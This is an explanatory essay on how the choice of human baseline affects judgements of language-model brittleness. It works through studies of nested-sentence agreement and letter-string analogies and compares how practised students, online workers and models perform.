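# Which humans serve as the baseline when judging machine brittleness

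## What a human baseline is and how it can change a verdict

A human baseline is the level of human performance, measured or assumed, that researchers compare a model against. Developers score language models and image classifiers on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and many benchmarks include a human score for comparison. That score may come from a controlled experiment with a hundred participants, from a few graduate students, or sometimes only from an author's assumption about what anyone would answer. Claims that a model is "superhuman", or that it fails in ways no person would, depend on this baseline.

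A model is brittle if it loses a lot of accuracy after a change to the task that should not matter to a solver who understands it. For example, it may solve a word problem but get it wrong when someone adds an irrelevant sentence. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), separates brittleness from plain low performance, which is already visible in the original score. A brittle model scores well until someone varies the question. In one of the survey's examples, minor rewording of standard tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, drastically lowered models' scores.

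Calling a model brittle assumes that the alteration to the task "should not matter", and human results help test that assumption even if nobody has called the model "unhumanlike". If attentive people also lose twenty points on the altered version, perhaps the alteration made the task harder, and the model's loss is then weaker evidence that it never grasped the task.

Such a test measures level, which is accuracy on one version of the task, and drop, which is accuracy on the standard version minus accuracy on the altered one. A model's failure can be unhumanlike in level, if the model gets fewer altered items right than people do, or in drop, if the change lowers its accuracy more than theirs. It can also be unhumanlike in kind, if the model makes different mistakes than people do, even at equal accuracy.

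A difference in the kind of error is the easiest of these to miss, because a table of scores does not show it. *Edustories* (2026), a collection of real classroom cases, had education experts and language models predict how each case turned out. The best model, Qwen-3-30B, was 58.0% accurate, about the same as the weaker experts (57.3% to 58.7%). But it mainly confused short-term success with long-term success, while the best expert mostly mistook failures for short-term successes and recognised 84% of the long-term successes.

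Researchers can test whether a model and people miss the same items by counting how often they disagree. If the model has accuracy a, people have accuracy h, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on a share a(1 − h) + h(1 − a) of the items. Fewer disagreements mean that they tend to miss the same items. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to questions about pictures. For SigLIP, a model that encodes picture and text separately, independent errors would have produced about 430 disagreements with people who had seen each picture for 80 milliseconds, but there were about 370. The errors of models that process picture and question together overlapped most, on average, with those of people who had looked for as long as they liked. How closely a model's errors match human errors therefore depends partly on which people are tested and under which conditions.

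### The people and their conditions

Online workers, who earn a fee per task on platforms such as Mechanical Turk or Prolific, are a common choice because researchers can recruit many of them quickly. They can still be a fairly select group. *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark about when to follow an imperfect rule, accepted only workers aged 23 or older with work experience, and excluded students and full-time homemakers. Seven workers judged each of 1,200 scenarios, with the same instructions as the models. Some scenarios were attention checks that told the worker which answer to pick.

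University participant pools supply students, who take part for course credit or a small fee and come mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. For technical subjects, researchers may turn to domain experts. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), which tests whether a solver can find the missing decision in a research plan, used researchers with machine-learning experience, who located the gaps substantially better than the models did. Its human score came from answers adjudicated to settle disagreements, so it is closer to the score of a small committee than to that of one researcher.

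Some authors answer the questions themselves, already knowing what the test is meant to measure. Others test no one and infer that no person would make an error because it strikes them as absurd.

The same people can also score very differently depending on how they are tested. Kang and colleagues gave people 960 picture questions from ten benchmarks. The pictures appeared for 80 milliseconds or with no time limit, and the question came either before the picture or only after it. Average human accuracy ranged from 66.9% with a glimpse and the question afterwards to 81.0% with unlimited time and the question first. On one benchmark the gap reached 24 points. Of the same 20 models, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse, and 6 beat the people who saw the question first and had unlimited time.

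Tools and format matter as well. On V\*, a benchmark of small details in large pictures, the published human score is 98.95%, while Kang and colleagues' participants never averaged above 60.6%, even with unlimited time. The comparison is rough, because the published figure covers the full benchmark in its original format, but small targets may have been too small to see on a fixed-size screen. Elsewhere in the study, people's scores fell by 16 to 21 points when questions went from two answer options back to the original two to five. Pay and the rules for excluding participants also matter.

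### One model, several verdicts

In an invented example of how the verdict depends on the baseline, a model gets 90% of the standard items right and 60% of the altered ones. Experts go from 97% to 95%, and online workers from 80% to 55%. The last two rows of the table summarize the same workers' answers in different ways, assuming the workers' errors are independent.

| Solver | Standard | Altered | Drop in points |
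|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 90% | 60% | 30 |
| Experts, average | 97% | 95% | 2 |
| Online workers, average | 80% | 55% | 25 |
| Majority of five workers | 94% | 59% | 35 |
| At least one of five workers right | almost 100% | 98% | 2 |

The model's drop looks unhumanlike next to the experts', which is one-fifteenth the size. It looks ordinary next to the average worker's, and the model scores higher than the average worker on both versions. With 100 independent answers in each cell, the 5-point difference between the model's drop and the workers' would be well within sampling noise, but the 28-point difference from the experts' would not.

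The bottom rows, which pool the workers' answers, are less intuitive. A majority vote improves accuracy a lot when each voter is right 80% of the time but hardly at all at 55%, so it raises human accuracy and also enlarges the human drop. Against that baseline, the model is more robust than the humans. If an item counts as solved whenever at least one worker in five solves it, the workers become as robust as the experts, even though their individual answers are unchanged. Kang and colleagues used the majority answer as the human response when they compared errors item by item.

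Brittleness can also be measured by the ratio of the new error rate to the old one, instead of by the drop in points of accuracy. The model's error rate quadruples, from 10% to 40%, while the workers' rises from 20% to 45%, a little more than double, and the experts' rises from 3% to 5%. By this measure, the model does worse than either group. Points of accuracy are more commonly used, but on any scale it is hard to compare a solver who starts near perfect accuracy with one who starts lower.

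### What careless answers do to a baseline

Some participants do not read the questions. Suppose a share c of the answers are guesses, which succeed at a rate g (0.25 with four options), and the remaining answers are right at a rate p. Then

observed accuracy = (1 − c)p + cg.

Now let attentive accuracy be p₁ on the standard items and p₂ on the altered ones, with the same c and g for both. The term cg appears in both scores and cancels in the subtraction:

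observed drop = (1 − c)(p₁ − p₂).

Constant carelessness therefore lowers the human level, as long as attentive people beat guessing, and this makes the model look better. It also shrinks the human drop, which makes people look more robust than they are and the model more brittle by comparison.

Suppose that a fifth of the workers' answers in the example were guesses among four options. Their scores of 80% and 55% would then mean that their attentive answers were right about 94% and 62.5% of the time. That drop of 31 points is slightly larger than the model's, so guessing would have made the workers look less brittle than they were. But guessing at a constant rate could not explain the difference between the experts' scores and the workers'. If 24% of the experts' answers were guesses, their 97% would fall to about 80%, the same as the workers' first score, but their 95% would fall only to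 78%, well above the workers' 55%.

*The effectiveness of warning statements in reducing careless responding* (Brühlmann, Memeti and colleagues, 2024) reports estimates that 3% to almost 50% of participants in online surveys are inattentive. At the upper end, the formula cuts a measured drop nearly in half. Inattention can also make differences between conditions disappear. *Conducting perception research over the internet*, a tutorial review, describes a study in which 46% of participants failed a check that told them to click a small circle instead of answering on the scale. Two classic effects in judgement and decision-making showed up only after the researchers excluded those people. The review cites the case as a warning that laboratory participants can be inattentive too.

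This assumes that people are equally careless on both versions, which may not be true. If the altered items are longer or come later in the session, people may guess more. Suppose participants get 97% right on both versions when attentive, but guessing rises from 10% of answers on the original to 40% on the altered version. Their observed accuracy would fall from about 90% to 68%, even though they understand both versions equally well.

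The success rate of careless answers, g, can also change between versions. Someone who skims a famous riddle and gives the famous answer is right on the standard version and wrong on the altered one. If g falls from g₁ to g₂, the observed drop gains an extra term, c(g₁ − g₂), where c is the share of answers that are careless. If a fifth of answers are careless and their success rate falls from 90% to zero, this term is 18 points. The direction of the bias therefore depends on what careless people do, and a researcher has to find that out instead of assuming that they guess at random.

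Excluding people who fail attention checks addresses most of this, provided that the checks test whether people read the question and not how well they can solve it. A hard check also removes attentive people who are weak solvers, so the baseline then represents a selected group instead of the average worker, and the change is easy to miss.

### Typical people or matched conditions

Whether to exclude careless answers depends on what the baseline is for, and the philosophers and psychologists who have written on the subject disagree somewhat.

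*Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) responds to critics who say deep neural networks are unlike human minds, partly because they are brittle. Buckner argues that these critics examine the machine's performance closely but accept assumptions about human performance without checking them. This bias is called anthropofabulation, which means defining a mental capacity by the human case and then exaggerating how well humans do. It has also affected animal research. Scientists compared children sitting on a caregiver's lap with chimpanzees facing strangers from behind Plexiglas, and attributed the difference in results to species.

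The critics' main evidence was the adversarial example, an image altered or constructed to make a network misclassify it. Some look like noise to people, yet a network will label one "crossword puzzle". Buckner replies that the network had to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people were free to call the image nonsense. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a list of labels too, those people predicted the networks' choices with high accuracy. Buckner also cites a separate experiment in which networks trained only on adversarial examples classified ordinary images well. So the features that misled the networks were real regularities that people may be unable to see.

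Buckner proposes scoring people from evidence, "warts and all". This rules out using an imagined person who never makes mistakes as the baseline. It doesn't settle whether to use the experts or the workers in the example, since both groups are real and both took the test. Buckner also leaves out language and the question of whether networks can transfer what they learn to very different tasks, so extending the argument to chatbots would need its own evidence.

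Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asks what the test is supposed to reveal. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it does on the day. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Infants drop their toys as if they had never heard of gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so the clumsiness probably lies in their hands. Firestone wants the same care for machines, and offers three ways to take it:

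- Put human limits on the machine. When researchers made an attack work on networks that saw images through a model of the retina, the altered images began to fool people as well, at least at brief exposures.
- Put machine limits on people, as with the fixed list of labels.
- Fit the task to each party. Human recognition collapses abruptly when an image patch shrinks past a critical size, and networks seemed to decline gradually, until researchers let the networks select their own patches and found the same abrupt fall.

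Some differences between people and machines remain even under a fairer comparison. Image networks of the period could not learn to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Neither poor eyesight nor a restricted set of answers could explain the gap. Firestone considers this good, though not conclusive, evidence of a real difference in competence.

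Buckner's baseline is ordinary people, while Firestone only partly advocates using people at their best. If the question is competence, a worker who did not read the item provides evidence as poor as that from a model given a garbled prompt, so the baseline should consist of people who understood the task and tried. This raises the human score but doesn't justify picking the top scorers. Firestone specifically warns against "imagining humans at our best" while the machine works in bad conditions, so allowances must be made for machines as well as humans.

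The weakness of this approach is that a defender of the model can always propose another obstacle between competence and performance to explain a failure. Firestone answers that each fair test rules out some of these explanations. The approach also has a practical limit, because a user who gets a wrong answer after a harmless rewording is not helped by what the model was capable of. For that user, performance is the right thing to measure in both humans and models.

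Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. They observe that researchers readily say a model got a right answer for the wrong reason, but rarely consider that a wrong answer may have a cause unrelated to the ability being tested. They call this auxiliary oversight. In one of their cases, a model that has to state which of two sentences is better English often does worse than the same model when researchers check which sentence it assigns the higher probability. The model had the grammatical knowledge, but the request for an explicit verdict kept it from using that knowledge. A tight limit on how much computation a model may use before answering, or interference between two mechanisms inside one network, can have the same effect.

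Millière and Rathkopf also criticise mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model which solves a problem by an unhuman method has not really solved it. This matters for errors that differ in kind from ours. They judge competence by whether the method is general, so an unfamiliar algorithm that works on new sums counts as competence at addition, while a memorised table of sums does not. By the same reasoning, a pattern of mistakes unlike ours is not in itself evidence of incompetence. To the objection that human cognition is the only yardstick available, they reply that it is a good place to start looking for competence but should not define what counts as competence.

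*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* cautions, however, that a test can be valid for people and still mislead about AI systems, which may reach the answer by memory or a shortcut. A matched human score would not reveal this, but altered items sometimes do, which is one reason to keep using them even when people find them hard too.

Proposals for measuring general intelligence in machines have to choose a human baseline. *A Definition of AGI* uses a "well-educated adult". In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions, answer format and tools as the model. They would report the percentage of the sample that the model outperforms, which reflects the spread among people that a single average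 hides. They use the median and the 99th percentile as markers. They also mention the sample's maximum as a somewhat stronger test, but its uncertainty is hard to estimate.

### What published baselines leave out

Readers could allow for most of these choices if researchers reported them. In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) made a checklist of recommendations drawn from the literatures on measurement theory and AI evaluation, and used it to review 115 published human baselines. They found shortcomings in both method and documentation, and concluded that existing practice is neither rigorous nor transparent enough to measure differences between people and models robustly.

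Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of questions about pictures and found that 52 had no human baseline. About 28 others gave a human score without the number of participants. One report stated a time limit and one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues note that these are gaps in documentation, and that some of the experiments may have been careful.

Reporting standards have begun to call for more detail about human baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities in AI developers' model reports, calls for the number of participants, how the developer recruited them, and how their test differed from the model's. Developers must justify summarizing the human scores with anything other than the mean or the measure used for the model. Those with no human baseline must explain why one would be inappropriate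 or infeasible.

Even a well-documented human score may not be enough to judge brittleness, because benchmarks usually test people only on the standard items. When someone later alters those items and the model's accuracy falls, nobody knows how much human accuracy would fall until people are tested on the altered items too.

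## Practised volunteers and unprepared models on nested sentences

Researchers who study nested sentences have tested people on both standard and altered items. In the best-known comparison, however, only the people had practised.

A centre-embedded sentence has one clause in the middle of another. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", the clause about the man interrupts the outer clause, "the keys are red". The verb "are" must agree with "keys", and "holds" with "man", so a reader has to remember that "keys" is plural while matching "holds" to a singular noun. The words "near the cabinet" make this harder by separating "man" from "holds", but they don't change which noun goes with which verb. A person or model is brittle if it gets the verb forms right without those three words but wrong with them.

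Linguists care about these sentences because they are a standard example of recursion, in which a rule applies to its own output, so that a clause can contain a clause that contains another. Many linguists, following Noam Chomsky, consider recursion a hallmark of human language, so a model's failure on these sentences seems to matter more than an ordinary grammatical error.

### The students in Milan

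In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) began by examining the individual units of an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time. It had learned Italian by predicting the next word in Wikipedia text. The researchers switched off its 1,300 units one by one and found that only a handful carried a subject's number (singular or plural) across a long gap. They reasoned that if those units were storing the outer subject's number, the network would have nowhere to store the inner subject's. It should then get the inner verb wrong, even though the outer subject and verb are further apart.

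The network received each sentence up to the verb and was scored on whether it assigned a higher probability to the right verb form than to the wrong one. Guessing would produce errors half the time. When one subject was singular and the other plural, and the inner clause was long, the network got the inner verb wrong more than half the time, usually because it matched the verb to the outer subject.

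The human baseline came from 61 psychology students at the University of Milano-Bicocca, all native Italian speakers, who took part for course credit. Each judged 540 sentences over two sessions of about 45 minutes, reading one word every half second. A third of the sentences were correct, a third had a verb with the wrong number, and the rest were fillers, many of them with other kinds of error. The students knew they were looking for violations of grammar or meaning. Each session began with 40 practice sentences, which covered every sentence type in the experiment but used different words. After every answer the screen showed "Bravo!" or "Peccato..." ("Too bad...").

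Like the network, the students made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, but they stayed above chance on even the hardest inner verbs. Lakretz and colleagues call this result marginal (p = 0.028). They concluded that the network does not process nested sentences in a truly recursive way, but left open how deeply it differs from people. Perhaps the network can track one long-distance pair and people can track two, and both fail when one more is added.

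The two error rates measure slightly different things. The network chose between two verb forms, while a student had to notice a bad verb in a sentence that might have contained some other error, or none. The students' rate also counted only the violations they missed, because a false alarm could not be assigned to either verb. Someone who tends to reject confusing sentences will miss few violations without being any better at matching verbs to subjects. For the students, then, 50% is only a rough estimate of the error rate from guessing, which matters because the result is so close to it.

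### Three extra words

Transformers, the design behind today's chatbots, soon replaced LSTMs. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021), Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues gave an English version of the test to four sizes of GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019. The models made almost no errors on the inner verb when the inner clause was short, but when it was three words longer, all four fell below chance in one condition. The researchers described the models' grammar as "brittle".

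In that condition, a singular inner subject came between two plural nouns, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red". The models tended to prefer "hold". They did not fall below chance when a plural subject came between two singular nouns, and they generally made more errors when the right verb was singular. Some of the failure may therefore come from a bias towards plural verbs rather than from the nesting. The earlier study used Italian partly to avoid this problem, since the English plural verb has the same form as the infinitive and is much more common than the singular.

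The GPT-2 study tested no new people. The "unlike humans" in its title refers to the students in Milan, who had judged sentences in another language, with instructions, practice and constant feedback. GPT-2 received only the beginning of a sentence.

### A prompt in place of practice

Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, challenged the comparison in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* The students had been told to look for errors, but a language model with no instructions just continues text, and ordinary text includes many agreement mistakes. To substitute for the students' preparation, Lampinen gave the model a short prompt of a few example sentences before each test item.

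The model was Chinchilla, a 2022 transformer, in versions with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Lappin (2026) summarises the results in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*. With two examples, the small version did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex nestings. The large version beat people on almost all the nested structures. Both versions improved significantly with eight examples.

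Lampinen also re-examined the students' answers. Millière (2024) reports in *Language Models as Models of Language* that, even after training, the students seem to have performed near chance the first few times they met the difficult structures. Their published average therefore combines early answers that were close to guesses with answers they gave after a good deal of correction.

| Solver | Preparation | Result on hard nested sentences |
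|---|---|---|
| Students, first few encounters | Instructions and practice with feedback | Near chance |
| Students, whole experiment | The same, plus feedback on every answer | Marginally above chance on the hardest verb |
| GPT-2, all four sizes | None | Below chance in one condition |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion parameters | Two examples | At least as good as the students |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | Two examples | Better than the students on almost all structures |

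The examples may not explain all of the improvement, because Chinchilla was newer and larger than GPT-2. But size alone had not been enough, since the much larger GPT-3 also failed to beat chance in the condition where GPT-2 had failed, according to Millière. Eight examples also helped more than two in the same model, so at least part of the improvement came from the prompt.

Lampinen refuted the claim that transformers as a class cannot handle long nested clauses while people can. GPT-2's scores without a prompt are still valid evidence of how that model handles a bare sentence. The LSTM's failure and the explanation that Lakretz and colleagues found in its units also stand, because Lampinen tested a different kind of network.

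Lampinen also did not show that Chinchilla handles nesting the way people do. Millière points out that high accuracy is proof of competence only if researchers also rule out shallow shortcuts. Lappin accepts that models now outperform people at this kind of agreement but thinks they use a different method, since they can look back at every earlier word while people have to filter and forget. Choosing the better of two verb forms is also a weaker achievement than recognising that a sentence is ungrammatical. In *Evaluating the Linguistic Competence of Large Language Models*, Wang found that GPT-2 and the later Gemma 2 separated grammatical from ungrammatical centre-embedded sentences by probability, but without the categorical division that native speakers make.

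When neither is prepared, students and GPT-2 still seem to make different kinds of errors. Students who scored near chance were more or less guessing, whereas GPT-2, in its worst condition, picked the wrong verb more often than the right one. The bias towards plural verbs may account for much of this difference.

### Whether examples teach the task

The two example sentences in Lampinen's prompt can hardly teach English agreement to a model that doesn't know it, but they might teach a narrower rule. If every example has the same structure as the test sentence, the model could learn to match the first verb with the second noun and answer correctly without any wider grasp of nesting. Its score would then no longer show what it had learned about grammar before the prompt. Testing the model on sentences nested differently from the examples would show whether it had learned only the narrower rule.

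The same suspicion applies to the students, who practised on every type of sentence in the experiment and learned after each answer whether it was right. They had far more opportunity to pick up such a rule than a model with two examples. If the examples disqualify Chinchilla's score, the students' scores after practice must be excluded too. The human baseline is then people's performance when they first see these sentences, which was close to guessing on the hard ones.

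A prompt is not exactly equivalent to practice. The students were told about their mistakes and could improve or get tired over an hour and a half, while the model saw only examples. But the mismatch does not obviously favour the model, since Lappin notes that the two-example prompt contained less information than the instructions people had received. Matching the preparation follows Firestone's advice to equalise performance conditions before drawing conclusions about competence. Researchers can do this by giving the model examples or by testing people without practice, which makes the human baseline much lower.

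### Nested sentences since 2025

More recent studies have mostly tested people without practice. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) recruited native English speakers on Prolific. Each participant did two practice items and then answered one question about one test sentence, so nobody could improve during the experiment. The models' prompts also contained examples, but for the same reason, none used the structures being tested.

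Some of the sentences had two levels of nesting, such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", and were followed by a question about whom the student liked. People answered 32.3% of these questions correctly, while GPT-5 and o3, two OpenAI models from 2025, answered 98% correctly. When the researchers reworded these sentences to remove the difficulty, people did better, but the strongest models scored about the same. People now looked more brittle than the strongest models, both in their scores on the nested sentences and in how much they gained from the rewording. This reversal did not extend to weak models such as one small version of Google's Gemma, which scored 20% on the doubly nested sentences.

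The people in this baseline worked under tighter limits than the models. They saw each word for 0.4 seconds, could not reread the sentence and had five seconds to answer, with late answers counted as wrong. The models had the whole sentence available throughout. Amouyal and colleagues suspect that models do so well on nesting because it strains working memory, and models have more of it than people do. If so, the 66-point gap partly reflects people's inability to look back, and it would probably shrink if they had the sentence in front of them. The gap is weak evidence about whether people know the grammar.

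The same experiment suggests that scoring below chance can be humanlike. It included garden-path sentences, which initially mislead the reader about their structure, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". Asked whether the man hunted the deer, people tend to say yes, although the sentence doesn't specify what he hunted. Their accuracy on sentences of this type was 13.3%, when chance was 50%. Some of those errors were presumably late answers, but people can evidently make systematic errors about grammar, as GPT-2 did.

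Deeper nesting still caused trouble for several 2025 models. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) wrote sentences with one to six nested clauses and asked who did what and what led to what. Without extended reasoning, the accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 fell from about 80% at a depth of one to between 24% and 52% at a depth of six. From a depth of three on, the models did better when the events were plausible than when they were implausible, such as a mailman seating a waiter, which suggests that they relied partly on what usually happens instead of on the grammar. Extended reasoning helped a great deal. On the hardest questions about plausible sentences at a depth of six, it raised Claude's accuracy from 18.0% to 58.8%.

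For comparison, Madhusudan and colleagues had 24 volunteers read one sentence each, so that they wouldn't get used to the format. On plausible sentences, their accuracy was 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% at depths one to four. The researchers contrast this uneven pattern with the models' steady decline and suggest that people may switch strategies. But each figure is based on 18 answers, from three people who each answered six questions about the same sentence. The rise from 39% to 72% is a change from 7 right answers to 13, which a slightly easier sentence at depth four could have produced.

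The comparison with the models is just as unstable. Averaged over the three grades of question, Claude without extended reasoning scored about 61% on plausible sentences at depth three, compared with the volunteers' 39%. At depth four it scored about 58%, compared with their 72%. The order reversed because the human score rose while Claude's barely changed, and that higher human score came from three different people reading a different sentence.

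## Students and online workers on letter-string analogies

In the dispute over letter-string analogies, both sides tested people on the altered items, but they recruited different people. A letter-string analogy is a puzzle such as "If 'a b c d' changes to 'a b c e', what should 'i j k l' change to?" Most people answer "i j k m", moving the last letter one place along the alphabet. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced these puzzles in 1984 to study analogy with as little outside knowledge as possible. They have no strictly correct answers, since "i j k e" also follows a rule (replace the last letter with "e"). Researchers score the more abstract answer as right because people generally prefer it.

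A model might solve such puzzles only because it has seen many alphabetical strings. To test this, researchers shuffle the alphabet and show the solver the new order. In an alphabet that begins "x y l k w b f z t n j r q", if "x y l k" changes to "x y l w", then "t n j r" should change to "t n j q". The rule is the same as before, so a large loss of accuracy would count as brittleness.

### The students at UCLA

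*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared OpenAI's GPT-3 with 57 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, who took part for course credit. The students saw one worked example and then solved 28 problems in random order. In the simplest problems, the example and the target differed only in their letters. Harder problems had up to three further differences, which the researchers called generalisations. For instance, the target might double every letter, so that "i i j j k k l l" becomes "i i j j k k m m".

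GPT-3 did better overall. Its odds of a right answer were 1.76 times the students', so on problems that students got right half the time, it would be right about 64% of the time. Most of this lead came from the simplest problems. GPT-3 and the students both did worse as the number of differences increased, and they tended to do poorly on the same types of problem. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy. They also noted that its accuracy fell when they left out the opening line, "Let's try to complete the pattern", but stayed within the normal range of the students' scores.

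### A different alphabet

Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 could have been trained on similar puzzles from the web. They reshuffled the alphabet and lengthened the step from one letter to two, so that "x y l k" changed to "x y l b". GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right on four of the six types of problem. Its accuracy stayed close to its earlier level only on problems that involved deleting a repeated letter or rearranging the given letters, neither of which requires finding a new letter.

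Webb had expected people to find the altered problems much harder too, so Hodel and West tested 121 undergraduates at the University of Washington, who received extra course credit. Each student solved six standard problems, six with the longer step, and six with both the longer step and the reshuffled alphabet. Their accuracy was about the same across all three types. Hodel and West used these scores only to check that the altered problems were fair. They argued that comparing a model with humans cannot settle whether the model reasons, since adults would probably outscore children on these puzzles and nobody would conclude that children cannot reason by analogy.

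Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, altered the alphabet by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or by replacing the letters with symbols. Their human baseline came from 263 online workers on Prolific, all native English speakers with a perfect approval record on the platform. The workers earned $7 for 14 problems, which were expected to take 20 to 30 minutes. They knew they would lose the money if they failed the attention checks, and four of them failed.

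On the standard alphabet, the workers beat the UCLA students on the simplest problems and did about as well on the harder ones. The scores below are averages over all the alphabets each solver received, standard and altered.

| Solver | Simplest | One generalisation | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific workers | 75.4% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-3 | 48.8% | 33.3% | 19.4% | 16.0% |
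| GPT-3.5 | 35.0% | 17.5% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | 27.1% | 21.9% | 19.5% |

On the simplest problems, the workers led the models by 27 to 40 points. The workers' accuracy hardly changed across alphabets, while the models' fell sharply, especially with symbols. The averages understate this difference because symbol problems made up 14% of the workers' answers and only 2% of the models'.

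One generalisation cut the workers' accuracy by more than half and their lead over GPT-3 to 2.5 points. This gap is misleadingly small because GPT-3's average leaves out the symbol problems, which Lewis and Mitchell ran at this level after GPT-3 was no longer available. Symbol problems made up 28% of the workers' answers, and the workers did much worse on them than on letters. If the workers got 20% of the symbol problems right, for example, they must have averaged about 42% on the rest, nine points above GPT-3.

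On problems with three generalisations, people and models all did badly on every alphabet. Both seem robust there only because their accuracy was already too low to fall much, so those problems can't show whether a model is brittle.

Lewis and Mitchell found a clearer drop in another of the original tasks, filling in the missing cell of a three-by-three grid of digits. On the standard grids, where the empty cell is always at the bottom right, GPT-4 beat a new group of Prolific workers, 81.0% to 71.5%. When the empty cell could be anywhere, GPT-4 fell to 47.7% and the workers scored 77.1%. GPT-4's 33-point loss would have looked unhumanlike next to any group of people whose scores stayed roughly steady, even a group that scored well below these workers.

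### If the UCLA students had been the baseline

For the simplest problems on the standard alphabet, the choice of baseline did change whether GPT-3 outperformed humans. When Lewis and Mitchell repeated the original test, GPT-3 scored about the same as it had in the first study, but it was above the UCLA average and below the Prolific one. The prompt may explain part of this reversal. When Lewis and Mitchell compared the models with the workers, they listed the alphabet in the prompt even if it was the standard one, and Hodel and West had found that adding such a line lowered GPT-3's accuracy on standard problems.

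The altered alphabets are harder to judge, because nobody gave them to the UCLA students. *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that human accuracy on the simplest problems ranged from 20% to 80% in the UCLA study and from 50% to 100% in Lewis and Mitchell's, depending on the condition. If the UCLA students had trailed the online workers by 20 to 30 points on every alphabet, they would have averaged about 45% to 55%, compared with 49% for GPT-3, and the human lead in average accuracy would have more or less disappeared.

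UCLA students would probably also have lost less accuracy than GPT-3 when the alphabet and the step changed. The best available stand-in for them is the Washington students, who scored only marginally higher on the standard problems and lost almost no accuracy after the change. GPT-3 lost most of its accuracy on four of the six problem types. A student baseline could therefore make GPT-3 look better than people on the familiar alphabet but still make it look brittle.

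This reasoning covers only the simplest problems. Neither group of students attempted the harder ones in an altered alphabet, so it is unknown whether they would have done as badly as the workers. It is also unclear why the workers beat the UCLA students. Lewis and Mitchell suggest that the cause could be either the people or the procedure. The workers had half as many problems, money at stake and an alphabet to consult, while Webb and colleagues mention no alphabet for their students. To separate these explanations, someone would have to give students and workers the same problems under the same conditions.

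### Analogy or counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a reshuffled alphabet adds a second task. The solver has to locate letters in an unfamiliar list and work out how far apart they are, and language models are bad at counting. To remove this obstacle, they tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It usually wrote code to look up each letter's position, even though it wasn't told to.

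They also collected a new human baseline on Prolific, where 99 workers solved problems with a one-letter step and another 97 solved problems with a two-letter step. Each worker received $3 for six problems and one attention check, which everyone passed.

In the version that Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) published under the same title, GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the problems by itself. It did better when it could reason in writing before answering, but still scored below the workers, and it matched them when it could run code. When the researchers told the code-running model not to use code, its accuracy was 22.5%, so the improvement came from using code.

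Judging by the error counts in the 2024 preprint, GPT-4 with code solved 40 of 60 one-step problems and 30 of 60 two-step ones. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) reports that the workers averaged 51.5% on two-step problems. GPT-4 with code probably didn't rely on memorised answers, because it did about equally well on a newly invented alphabet.

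Two other results support the idea that counting was a real obstacle. GPT-4 was right 10.8% of the time when asked how far apart two letters were in the reshuffled alphabet. The answer was never more than two places in either direction, so picking at random among the possible answers would have done better. On one type of two-step problem, GPT-4 with code got nine out of ten wrong. In those nine, it wrongly assumed a step of one instead of using code to measure it.

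Lewis and Mitchell disagree that the puzzles require counting. They argue that a solver only needs to know which letter comes after "b", not that "b" is the sixth letter. They had tested the models on this, and in the altered alphabets GPT-4 named the next letter every time and the previous letter at least 97% of the time. This is a good objection for one-step problems, where GPT-4 evidently had the knowledge it needed and still often failed. It is weaker for two-step problems. The test also asked about one letter at a time, while an analogy requires looking up several letters and realising that those lookups matter. Lewis and Mitchell also point out that code helped less with sorting a sequence or repairing a wrong letter in it.

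The reply therefore changes the explanation of GPT-4's failure more than it changes the comparison with people. In Firestone's terms, it identifies something that kept GPT-4's performance below its competence. But the workers had no code either, and they did more than twice as well as GPT-4 did without it. A user who gave GPT-4 an unfamiliar alphabet and no tools would still have seen it fail in a way that most of these workers did not.

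The remaining errors were fairly humanlike in kind. Webb and colleagues found that 38% of the wrong answers from GPT-4 with code followed a valid but less abstract rule, such as swapping the second and fourth letters instead of sorting the string. So did 39% of the wrong answers from Lewis and Mitchell's workers.

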